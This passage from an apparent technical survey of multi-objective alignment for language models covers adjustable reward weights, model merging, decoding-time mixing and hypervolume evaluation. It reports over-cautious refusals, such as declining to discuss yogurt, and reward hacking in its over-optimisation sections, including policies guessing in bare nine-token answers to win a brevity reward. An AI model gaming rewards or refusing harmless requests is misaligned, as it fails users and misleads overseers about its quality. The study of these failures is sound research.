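
At each step, the method first tests the policy on a small batch of prompts with weights from the current distribution. It then updates each parameter by

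α_i ← α_i · exp(−η g_i),

where η is a step size and g_i estimates how much the average score would rise if α_i rose. Weights on which the policy scores badly therefore become more common. This update uses scores close to each response's rank in the batch, so an objective with larger numbers doesn't dominate it. The policy then trains with PPO on the raw weighted sum, with prompts that begin with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful".

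Lee and colleagues compared this with three fixed distributions. A fixed α of 5 was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs. A policy trained on one pair also responded to weights for the other, covering four to five times the range of the starting model with the same prompts, so it had evidently learned, in part, to follow stated weights in general.

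However, the settings with the lowest scores aren't necessarily the ones with the most left to learn. In the locked-car example, the best possible weighted score is 0.9 when one objective has all the weight and 0.5 when the weights are equal. MAESTRO would keep moving towards equal weights even after the policy had reached the best score there. A rule based on how far each score falls below the best achievable one would avoid this, but would need an estimate of the best score for every setting.

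The evidence on MO-ODPO conflicts. Xie and colleagues found it the strongest of their baselines, but in Lee and colleagues' reproduction its answers barely changed with the weights. Lee and colleagues attribute this to their own set-up, in which they trained low-rank adapters on Llama 2 7B. If the starting model's two responses differ on only one objective, the same response is preferred at nearly every weighting, and the policy learns nothing about the weights. The two groups may also have tested different losses. Xie and colleagues describe the baseline as a weighted sum of one DPO loss per objective, whereas Gupta and colleagues label each pair by its weighted total.

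### Merging parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one model per objective from the same starting point and averaged their parameters θ_i with the user's weights:

θ(w) = Σ_i w_i θ_i.

Merging models by averaging their parameters depends on their hidden units being aligned. If two networks compute the same function but store two hidden units, a and b, in opposite order, averaging gives two copies of a blend of a and b, and the merged network no longer computes the function. Starting from the same pre-trained model keeps the units aligned, provided that training doesn't move the parameters too far. Merging fails for networks trained separately from scratch.

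The method relies on an assumption called linear mode connectivity. For every objective k, the merged model's average reward R_k must be at least the weighted average of the separate models' rewards:

R_k(Σ_i w_i θ_i) ≥ Σ_i w_i R_k(θ_i).

This is a modest requirement, because a developer could match the right-hand side by choosing one of the models at random for each prompt. A useful merge has to do better, so Rame and colleagues also make the stronger assumption that the merged models cover the Pareto front. They prove that both assumptions hold approximately when the rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters with compatible curvature, which is a reasonable approximation only if the models stay close together.

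With LLaMA-7B, the merged models did better than the straight line between the two specialists' results and came close to models trained separately for each weighting. On a version of hypervolume where lower is better, merging scored 0.367 on news summaries, against 0.340 for separate training, and 1.176 on Reddit posts, against 1.186.

Merging cannot always produce the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards under a KL penalty, as *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows. It also does badly when the specialists have learned opposing preferences, as DPO soups did on mostly conflicting pairs. Bone Soups, a later variant, trains each specialist on a mixture of rewards, such as 70 per cent one and 30 per cent the other, so that the models differ less before they are merged. Lee and colleagues found that its results depend heavily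 on the mixture and collapse for some mixtures.

### Mixing output distributions

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives a more principled way to combine specialists. Suppose each specialist π_i is optimal for its own reward r_i, with the same reference model and the same β. Rearranging the formula gives exp(r_i / β) = Z_i · π_i / π_ref, where Z_i is that specialist's normalising term. The best policy for the weighted sum is proportional to

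π_ref · exp(Σ_i w_i r_i / β) = π_ref · Π_i (Z_i · π_i / π_ref)^{w_i}.

The Z_i don't depend on the response, so they drop out when the probabilities are normalised. What remains is

π_w(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^{1 − Σ w_i} · Π_i π_i(y|x)^{w_i}.

If the weights sum to one, the reference model cancels out, and the best policy is proportional to the weighted geometric mean of the specialists. A developer can compute it without the reward models or further training.

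In the locked-car example with β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the helpfulness specialist gives A 98.6 per cent of the time and the harmlessness specialist gives C just as often. Each gives the balanced answer (B) only 1.1 per cent of the time. Their equally weighted geometric mean gives A and C 36 per cent of the time each and B 22 per cent, exactly the same as training on the weighted sum. Choosing a specialist by coin flip would leave B at 1.1 per cent. The geometric mean favours responses to which neither specialist assigns a very low probability.

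This result is about whole responses, but a language model writes one token at a time. Multi-Objective Decoding, Shi and colleagues' method, multiplies the specialists' probabilities for the next token, each raised to its weight, and picks the token with the highest product. This is the same as taking a weighted sum of their logits. If a developer samples from the mixture instead, each step has to divide by

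N(y_<t) = Σ_s Π_i π_i(s | x, y_<t)^{w_i},

where y_<t is the text so far and s runs over every possible next token. With non-negative weights that sum to one, N equals 1 where the specialists agree and is smaller where they disagree. The exact policy normalises only once, over whole responses.

Suppose both specialists open with "Call a locksmith" half the time and "Try this" the other half. After the first opening they continue identically. After the second, the helpfulness specialist explains the method 90 per cent of the time and gives a warning 10 per cent of the time, and the harmlessness specialist does the reverse. With equal weights, the locksmith answer has a geometric mean of 0.5, and the other two have √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.15 each. Dividing by the total of 0.8 gives the exact policy, which suggests a locksmith 62.5 per cent of the time. Mixing token by token suggests one only 50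 per cent of the time, because the probability of each opening doesn't reflect how much the specialists disagree afterwards. Similarly, picking the most likely token each time may miss the most likely response. Shi and colleagues expect the loss to be small.

PRISM, the method of *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, adds a policy trained to fail. It has one positive policy π_k⁺ per reward and a negative policy π⁻ that learns responses scoring badly on any of them. It combines them as

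π* ∝ Π_k (π_k⁺)^{α_k} / (π⁻)^γ, with Σ_k α_k − γ = 1,

so the exponents again sum to one. All the policies share one network and differ only in a learned prefix, much as MAHALO's objectives share a network and differ in their output heads. The paper presents the step from responses to tokens as exact, because the normalising terms are the same for every candidate token. That is true at any one point in the text, but the terms change from one context to the next, which is what shifted the result in the locksmith example.

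PRISM gives only limited evidence of control. Among three weightings tested on a 3-billion-parameter model, favouring correctness gave the highest accuracy on one set of tool calls (31.5 per cent), and favouring format gave the most well-formed calls (98.1 per cent). But on the same test set, the main configuration reached 31.1 per cent accuracy and 99.3 per cent well-formed calls. Changing the weights therefore hardly affected accuracy, and favouring format produced fewer well-formed calls than the main configuration.

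### Cost and control

Lee and colleagues compared several methods on harmlessness and helpfulness, using Llama 2 7B and the BeaverTails prompts. One of them, Panacea, feeds the reward weights into adapter layers instead of the prompt. The last column of the table gives each method's weighted reward at the setting where it did worst.

| Method | Training, GPU hours | Hypervolume | Lowest weighted reward |
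|---|---|---|---|
| One PPO run per weighting (11 runs) | 101.9 | – | – |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.5 | 8.79 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 9.48 | 0.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 6.60 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.72 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.59 | 0.76 |

Each ordinary PPO run took about 9.3 hours, and MAESTRO covered every setting in roughly the time of one run. Merging needs one run per objective, so it took twice as long to train here and would take ten times as long with ten objectives. Multi-Objective Decoding takes as long to train as merging. However, the advantage of a single run depends on the objectives. On summaries, where the two reward models were nearly unrelated and there was little trade-off to learn, MAESTRO and Bone Soups had about the same hypervolume (1.48 and 1.47).

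These methods differ in how much computation and memory they need at use. A model with weights in its prompt runs like any other. A merged model is just as fast, but each setting needs its own merged copy, which is awkward for a service whose users want different settings. Mixing distributions requires a pass through every specialist for every token. PRISM runs its branches in parallel, which keeps the delay short, but computation and memory grow with the number of branches.

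Mixing follows the weighted objective more closely than merging does. With three equally weighted objectives, Shi and colleagues report 12.8 per cent more reward from mixing than from parameter merging, although a percentage is hard to interpret when the scores have no fixed zero. Mixing did worse than separate training runs at balancing harmlessness and humour. Unlike merging, it can combine models of different sizes, provided they share a tokenizer.

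He and colleagues measured control by checking whether the order of the outcomes matched the order of the weights. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, MOC scored 1.00 on both pairs of objectives, Rewarded Soups 1.00 and 0.96, and Rewards-in-Context 0.78 and 0.91. A model can score perfectly even if its behaviour hardly changes, so the range of outcomes matters too. On humour and helpfulness, MOC's hypervolume was 14.2, against 6.8 for separately trained models. A specialist fully trained for one weighting should do at least as well at that weighting as a shared model, so the separate runs were probably undertrained or poorly tuned. There were also only five of them, compared with 11 settings for MOC.

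All these measures describe averages. Gupta and colleagues caution that weights in the prompt guide the outcome but do not guarantee it. The overlap that Xie and colleagues found means an answer at a cautious setting can be less safe than one at a permissive setting.

### Who sets the weights

Rame and colleagues argue that fixing the trade-off before training leaves the choice to engineers and hides it from everyone else. Choosing after training lets people see the options first. But the one choosing could be the developer, a business that builds on the model, or the user. He and colleagues suggest a small translation module that would turn ordinary requests into weights, so users might set weights without knowing it.

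Letting users set the weight on humour or length is fairly harmless, but the people at risk from a low safety weight are often not the ones who set it. If the safety weight can go to zero, the developer also has to train a model that ignores harm at that setting, like the helpfulness-only model in the GAPO experiments. Multi-Objective Decoding accepts negative weights too, so a user with free control could make the model favour harmful responses.

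Less extreme settings can fail too. Gupta and colleagues asked several models how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller, with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness. MO-ODPO's model advised against it and listed the risks. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same kind of prompt suggested a fake résumé with made-up skills. The Rewards-in-Context model also suggested a fake résumé but warned about getting caught.

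A developer can limit the range of weights, as Wang and colleagues did for verbosity, and reject anything outside it before the prompt reaches the model. If the weights are plain text, the service also has to stop users from writing their own. Even with a minimum weight on harmlessness, a large enough gain in helpfulness can still outweigh a loss in harmlessness. A safer design, which none of these experiments tests, would apply the same constraint or veto at every setting and let users adjust only the other objectives.

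A fixed safety level can also be too strict. With all the weight on harmlessness, MAESTRO's model refused to name animals that people hunt for fun. With equal weights, it listed several and mentioned licences and local laws. On Anthropic's prompts, policies with heavy harmlessness weights refused even to discuss the health benefits of yogurt, because the reward model gave refusals high scores. If users can't lower the setting, the developer has to find a level that also works for people who ask questions like these.

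## Over-optimisation and how results are measured

The policies that refused to discuss yogurt had high harmlessness scores. Their measured reward had risen while the quality it was meant to measure had fallen, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. A reward vector might make this less likely, because a trick that raises one score may lower another, or it might only make the problem easier to see. So far, the evidence that a vector exposes hacking is stronger than the evidence that it prevents it.

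To measure over-optimisation, researchers need a more accurate measure of response quality than the reward model. Human raters are expensive, so many studies use a substitute that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced. As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes it, a large "gold" model labels responses in place of people, a smaller proxy model learns from those labels, and researchers optimise the policy against the proxy. Over-optimisation has begun when the proxy's score keeps rising but the gold score falls. Gold labels can differ from what people want, for example when labellers choose answers that only appear to match their intent, so a policy can pass this test and still be worse.

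### When one objective can check another

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a trick that raises the weighted score on one objective produces no net gain if it lowers the weighted scores on the others by a larger total. The same is true of any weighted sum, including one computed before training, so this protection comes from measuring the other objectives, not from keeping them separate. It also fails if the other scores don't fall enough. With equal weights, a trick that raises apparent helpfulness by 0.4 and lowers correctness and harmlessness by 0.1 each still produces a net gain.

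One experiment shows how unreliable such checks can be. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator only on CLIP, which scores how well an image matches its prompt. Over 400 steps, CLIP rose by 7.3 per cent, while two scores that predict human preferences fell by 2.8 and 4.4 per cent. A check at step 200 would have given little warning, because CLIP was already up 3.4 per cent and neither preference score had fallen by even 0.1 per cent.

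A fourth score, ICT, rose by 6.2 per cent and so showed no sign of hacking, even though it predicts people's choices much better than CLIP does (87.6 per cent accuracy against 60.3). An accurate score can therefore be a poor check if it depends on the same features as the score used in training. Some of the change may also be a real trade-off between matching the prompt and looking good, which can't be distinguished from hacking with these scores.

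### The useful range of each reward

Each added objective is also another imperfect measure, with its own point beyond which a higher score no longer means better quality. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues call this the proxy point in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for similarity to the wording of a reference reply and another for matching its intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other measures of text quality and diversity as the true objective.

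In one study, training on either reward alone made the evaluation score rise and then fall. The reward value at which the score peaked is that reward's proxy point. A surface fitted to the data from these runs did not peak where both rewards were at their separate proxy points. An invented example shows how this can happen. Let quality be s − s²/4, where s is the sum of two rewards, so that quality peaks at s = 2. If one reward stays at 0.5 while the other rises, the proxy point of the rising reward appears to be 1.5. Raising both rewards to 1.5 gives a quality of only 0.75, compared with 1 at the peak.

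The surface's maximum is an estimate, since no single run reached it. It was still useful in the next experiment, where Moskovitz and colleagues used proxy points as constraints and adjusted the weights with the Lagrangian method. The best version kept the policy close to the starting model while holding each reward at its threshold. Its multipliers could become negative, so training pushed a reward back down if it overshot. Thresholds from the joint surface worked better than thresholds found one reward at a time, and moving them 10 per cent up or down made the results worse.

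This version also beat PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers had chosen PPO's weights from ten trial runs, the same number they used to find the thresholds. When they trained both for three times as long, the constrained policy held up better. Fixed weights that are right for one length of run can be wrong for a longer one. Here the vector prevents some over-optimisation, because a developer needs separate scores to stop each reward at its own limit. The method needs access to something close to the true objective, and the evidence comes from one small model with two rewards.

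### Attribute ratings inside the reward model

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model that has learned several attributes is harder to exploit. Its model, SMORM, has two outputs on one shared network. One gives a Bradley–Terry score learned from comparisons, and the other predicts HelpSteer2's attribute ratings. In the hardest test, the comparisons came from one dataset and the prompts for policy training came from another. The reward models and the policy all started from Gemma-2B, and the gold model had 7 billion parameters.

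The researchers optimised the proxy score in two ways, by training policies with PPO and by sampling up to 405 responses per prompt and keeping the one that scored highest. With SMORM, the gold score kept rising under both methods. GRM, which regularises the reward model by also training it to generate text, improved under PPO but got worse as the number of samples grew. ODIN, which separates quality from length, got worse under PPO but improved with more samples.

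Adding a second, separately trained attribute model was less successful. It helped under PPO, but the pair did worse than an ordinary single-score model when the researchers selected from many samples. Zhang and colleagues blame the weak attribute model, which was trained on much less data.

SMORM's single score worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute scores, so the policy could train on one number. The attribute scores helped earlier, when learning to predict them improved the shared network's features. RewardBench results fit this explanation. With 40,000 comparisons, joint training raised the single score's accuracy from 64.2 to 71.0 per cent, with the largest gain in safety (66.2 to 81.1).

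Zhang and colleagues also prove that a high single score guarantees a minimum average attribute score, up to an error term. But both scores are the reward model's predictions, so a response that both outputs score too highly also satisfies the theorem. The gold model gives only one score, so the experiment can't show whether some attributes got worse while the total improved. With a larger reward model, based on Mistral-7B, even the ordinary baseline showed no clear hacking in the hardest test, although SMORM still scored higher.

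### Easy rewards under pressure

Two studies from autumn 2026 trained policies on rewards of very unequal difficulty. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave equal weights to correct answers, correct format and length control in mathematics. Between steps 35 and 40 of a GRPO run, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 0.26 to 0.09. Reward and accuracy diverged in the same way in Verma's search agent. The separate scores made the failure obvious, but the training did not use them to stop it.

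Yuan and colleagues' remedy, AMRP, increases the weight on rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving. With GRPO, it raised average accuracy over three benchmarks from 37.5 per cent under equal weights to 60.7 per cent. The gains over equal weights were smaller with GDPO, where accuracy rose 4.7 points from 52.5 per cent, and with PPO, where it rose 3.5 points from 54.3 per cent. Much of the collapse therefore depended on combining equal weights with GRPO.

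*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test. It paired a reward for correctness with either a reward for answers under 200 tokens or a deliberately flawed reward for negative final answers. Only about 5 per cent of the problems had a negative answer. The table gives the share of new problems that a model solved at least once in four attempts.

| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B model | Brevity, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
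|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 63.4% | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| Equal sum, GRPO | 13.8% | 22.0% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 other | 20.2% | 21.3% | 4.0% | 61.6% |
| Minimum of the two | 14.2% | 21.9% | 38.7% | 5.1% |
| Lagrangian constraint | 14.0% | 22.2% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| MO-GRPO | 15.1% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Gated reward | 45.3% | 58.1% | 49.4% | 63.2% |

Under an equal sum with brevity, both models stopped reasoning and wrote a bare guess of about nine tokens. A simple model that Li and colleagues analyse explains why. A guess always earns the brevity reward, while a longer attempt is right with probability ρ. With weights w_P on correctness and w_A on brevity, the longer attempt has the higher expected reward only if

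ρ · w_P > w_A.

With equal weights this is impossible unless ρ exceeds 1, so guessing is the best policy for that reward however good the model is at mathematics. The chosen weights caused the collapse, and standardising the rewards separately, as MO-GRPO does, didn't prevent it. Ichihara and colleagues' translation runs with MO-GRPO did avoid hacking. The two results are compatible because MO-GRPO corrects for one reward varying more than another, not for one reward being much easier to earn.

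The minimum rule also failed, even though it gives no reward for a short wrong answer. At the start of training, short correct answers were far more often lucky guesses than brief solutions. The gated reward, which gives the second reward only for correct answers, avoids this problem because a long correct answer still receives half of the full reward. With this reward, the 4-billion-parameter model kept most of its accuracy and wrote answers 44 per cent shorter than when trained on correctness alone. The gated reward is a scalar used with ordinary GRPO, so the most successful method in the table didn't need a vector during policy training.

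Li and colleagues conclude that lowering a weight isn't a reliable defence. Their inequality suggests that weights of 0.9 and 0.1 should favour a real attempt whenever ρ is above 1/9, but GRPO's division by the spread cancels the small weight on problems where every answer is wrong. They tested a variant without that division, but only with equal weights. Running it with 0.9 and 0.1 would have been the obvious way to check whether a tuned sum can work.

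To choose the gate, their method first briefly trains a separate trial policy on each reward alone, before the main run. It then picks the reward that moves the policy least from its starting point. This chose correctness every time, because the trial policies for the other rewards moved at least 2.8 times as far. The test seems to detect shortcuts, but a small change doesn't prove that a reward is good, since a reward of pure noise would also leave the policy nearly where it started.

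### Hypervolume

Methods that offer several trade-offs are harder to compare, because each produces a set of average reward vectors. The usual summary is hypervolume. For a set of vectors P and a reference point **ref** that is worse than all of them, *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure* (2024) defines it as the volume of

{ **q** : **ref** < **q** < **p** for some **p** in P },

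where the inequalities apply to every entry. With two objectives, this is the area covered by rectangles that run from the reference point to each vector.

Take three policies with average scores of (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9), and put the reference point at the origin. Between 0 and 0.1 on the first objective, the covered area is 0.9 high. From 0.1 to 0.5 it is 0.5 high, and from 0.5 to 0.9 it is 0.1 high. The hypervolume is

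0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.33.

A rival method with a single policy at (0.55, 0.55) covers 0.55² ≈ 0.30, so the three policies win. But the winner depends on choices that have nothing to do with the policies:

| How the scores are treated | Three policies | One policy |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores, reference (0, 0) | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| First objective multiplied by 10, reference (0, 0) | 3.30 | 3.03 |
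| Original scores, reference (0.1, 0.1) | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Every score squared, reference (0, 0) | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Multiplying an objective by a constant does not change the ranking of methods. *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (2023) notes that rescaling each objective to run from 0 to 1 also preserves the ranking, which holds if the reference point is rescaled with the scores. A common mistake would be to rescale so that the worst observed score becomes 0 and then measure from (0, 0). This is equivalent to the third row, where the two extreme policies contribute nothing. Squaring preserves the order of policies on each objective but still reverses the result. Other nonlinear transformations, such as converting log-odds to probabilities, can also reverse it.

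Changing the reference point can also reverse a ranking without making any policy worthless. In an example from *Dominance Move* (2017), one set of solutions leads another by 44 to 40, but trails by 48 to 49 with a different reference point. For accuracies, zero is a natural choice because no score can be lower. Bradley–Terry scores have no lower limit, so researchers have to choose a reference point. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) places it a tenth of the observed range below the lowest score on each objective. In the example, this rule gives a reference point of (0.02, 0.02) and a near tie, 0.29 to 0.28. Careful researchers would fix the reference point before seeing the results and report whether the ranking holds under other reasonable choices.

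Hypervolume also favours methods tested at more settings, since adding a policy can never reduce it. The policies at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) alone cover only 0.17. A developer could reach every average on the line between them, and cover 0.49, by choosing between them at random for each prompt and varying the probabilities. Evaluating more settings can therefore raise a method's hypervolume even if its policies are no better than this random choice between two specialised policies. Noise can also raise hypervolume, because a lucky score enlarges the area, while an unlucky one may have no effect if another policy scores higher on both rewards.

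### Testing control

A large hypervolume doesn't show that users get the trade-off they asked for. To test control, evaluators can change the weights in steps, average each objective's scores at every step and check whether the averages change in the right order. For example, the weight on helpfulness might rise from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, with average helpfulness scores of 0.20, 0.40, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.80. Nine of the ten pairs of settings would then be in the right order. Evaluators should also report the range of outcomes.

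What counts as the right order needs some care when training includes a KL penalty. Let J₁(w) and J₂(w) be the average rewards of the best policy when objective 1 has weight w and objective 2 has weight 1 − w. The best policy for w scores at least as well at w as the best policy for another weight v, and the reverse holds at v. Adding these two inequalities gives

(w − v) · [(J₁(w) − J₂(w)) − (J₁(v) − J₂(v))] ≥ 0.

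So the gap J₁ − J₂ can't shrink as w rises, but both rewards can rise together. If objective 2 is a scaled-down copy of objective 1, for example, moving weight to objective 1 strengthens optimisation in the same direction and improves both. A test that requires objective 2 to fall would wrongly count this as a failure of control. Without the penalty, the best policies lie on the Pareto front, where one reward can rise only if the other falls or stays level.

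### What a sound comparison needs

A comparison between a vector method and a scalar one should meet five conditions:

- The final judge played no part in training.
- The paper reports each objective separately.
- Each method has several runs with different random seeds.
- Each method gets the same amount of tuning.
- One baseline is a scalar reward with well-chosen weights.

An independent judge matters because a policy can learn a reward model's mistakes. MAHALO's human-values scores came from reward models trained on the dataset that also supplied its training pairs. Testing on new problems matters too. WAS-PO raised the training reward but not accuracy on held-out prompts.

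Yuan and colleagues' mathematics results show why a single average isn't enough. The scores, which run from 0 to 100, are averages over three benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length control | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal weights, GRPO | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| AMRP, GRPO | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Equal weights look best in the last column, although they reduce the model's accuracy by a third. Averages over responses can mislead in the same way. Ba and colleagues therefore measure the share of images that beat a baseline on every reward and the share that lose to it on every reward. Their method improved 48 per cent of images on two rewards at once, but only 17 per cent on all four.

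Few papers meet all five conditions. The table lists the judge and the scalar baseline for five papers, including the one by Fang and colleagues that introduced ORPG.

| Paper | Final judge | Scalar baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and colleagues | Text measures outside the reward, which also set the thresholds | Weights chosen from ten runs |
| Ichihara and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, not used in training | Unweighted sum |
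| Li and colleagues (*Multi-Reward Hacking*) | Known answers and unit tests | Equal weights and 0.9/0.1, with more weights in one setting |
| Yuan and colleagues | Known answers in mathematics, the training reward model for chat | Equal weights, plus one mix that doubled the weight on accuracy |
| Fang and colleagues | Known answers in mathematics, the training reward models for chat | GRPO without ORPG's rule for comparing lengths |

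Moskovitz and colleagues come closest, with five seeds for most experiments and equal tuning, but they had already used their judge to help choose the thresholds. For chat, Yuan and colleagues used ArmoRM for both training and judging. AMRP beat equal weights by only about half a point out of 100 on chat, which is too small a lead to mean much without an independent judge.

Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, surveys 47 methods and concludes that multi-objective approaches consistently outperform single-objective ones when objectives conflict. The survey's comparison table can't support such a general claim, because it lists different benchmarks for different methods and gives no common set of results.

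Slightly improving the scalar baseline can remove much of an apparent gain. Ichihara and colleagues compared GRPO with MO-GRPO on Japanese translation. When they removed only GRPO's division by the standard deviation and still added the raw rewards, the gap in the judge's preferences shrank by nearly half with a Qwen model and by about a fifth with Llama. Neither scalar version had tuned weights, so tuning them could shrink the remaining gaps further.
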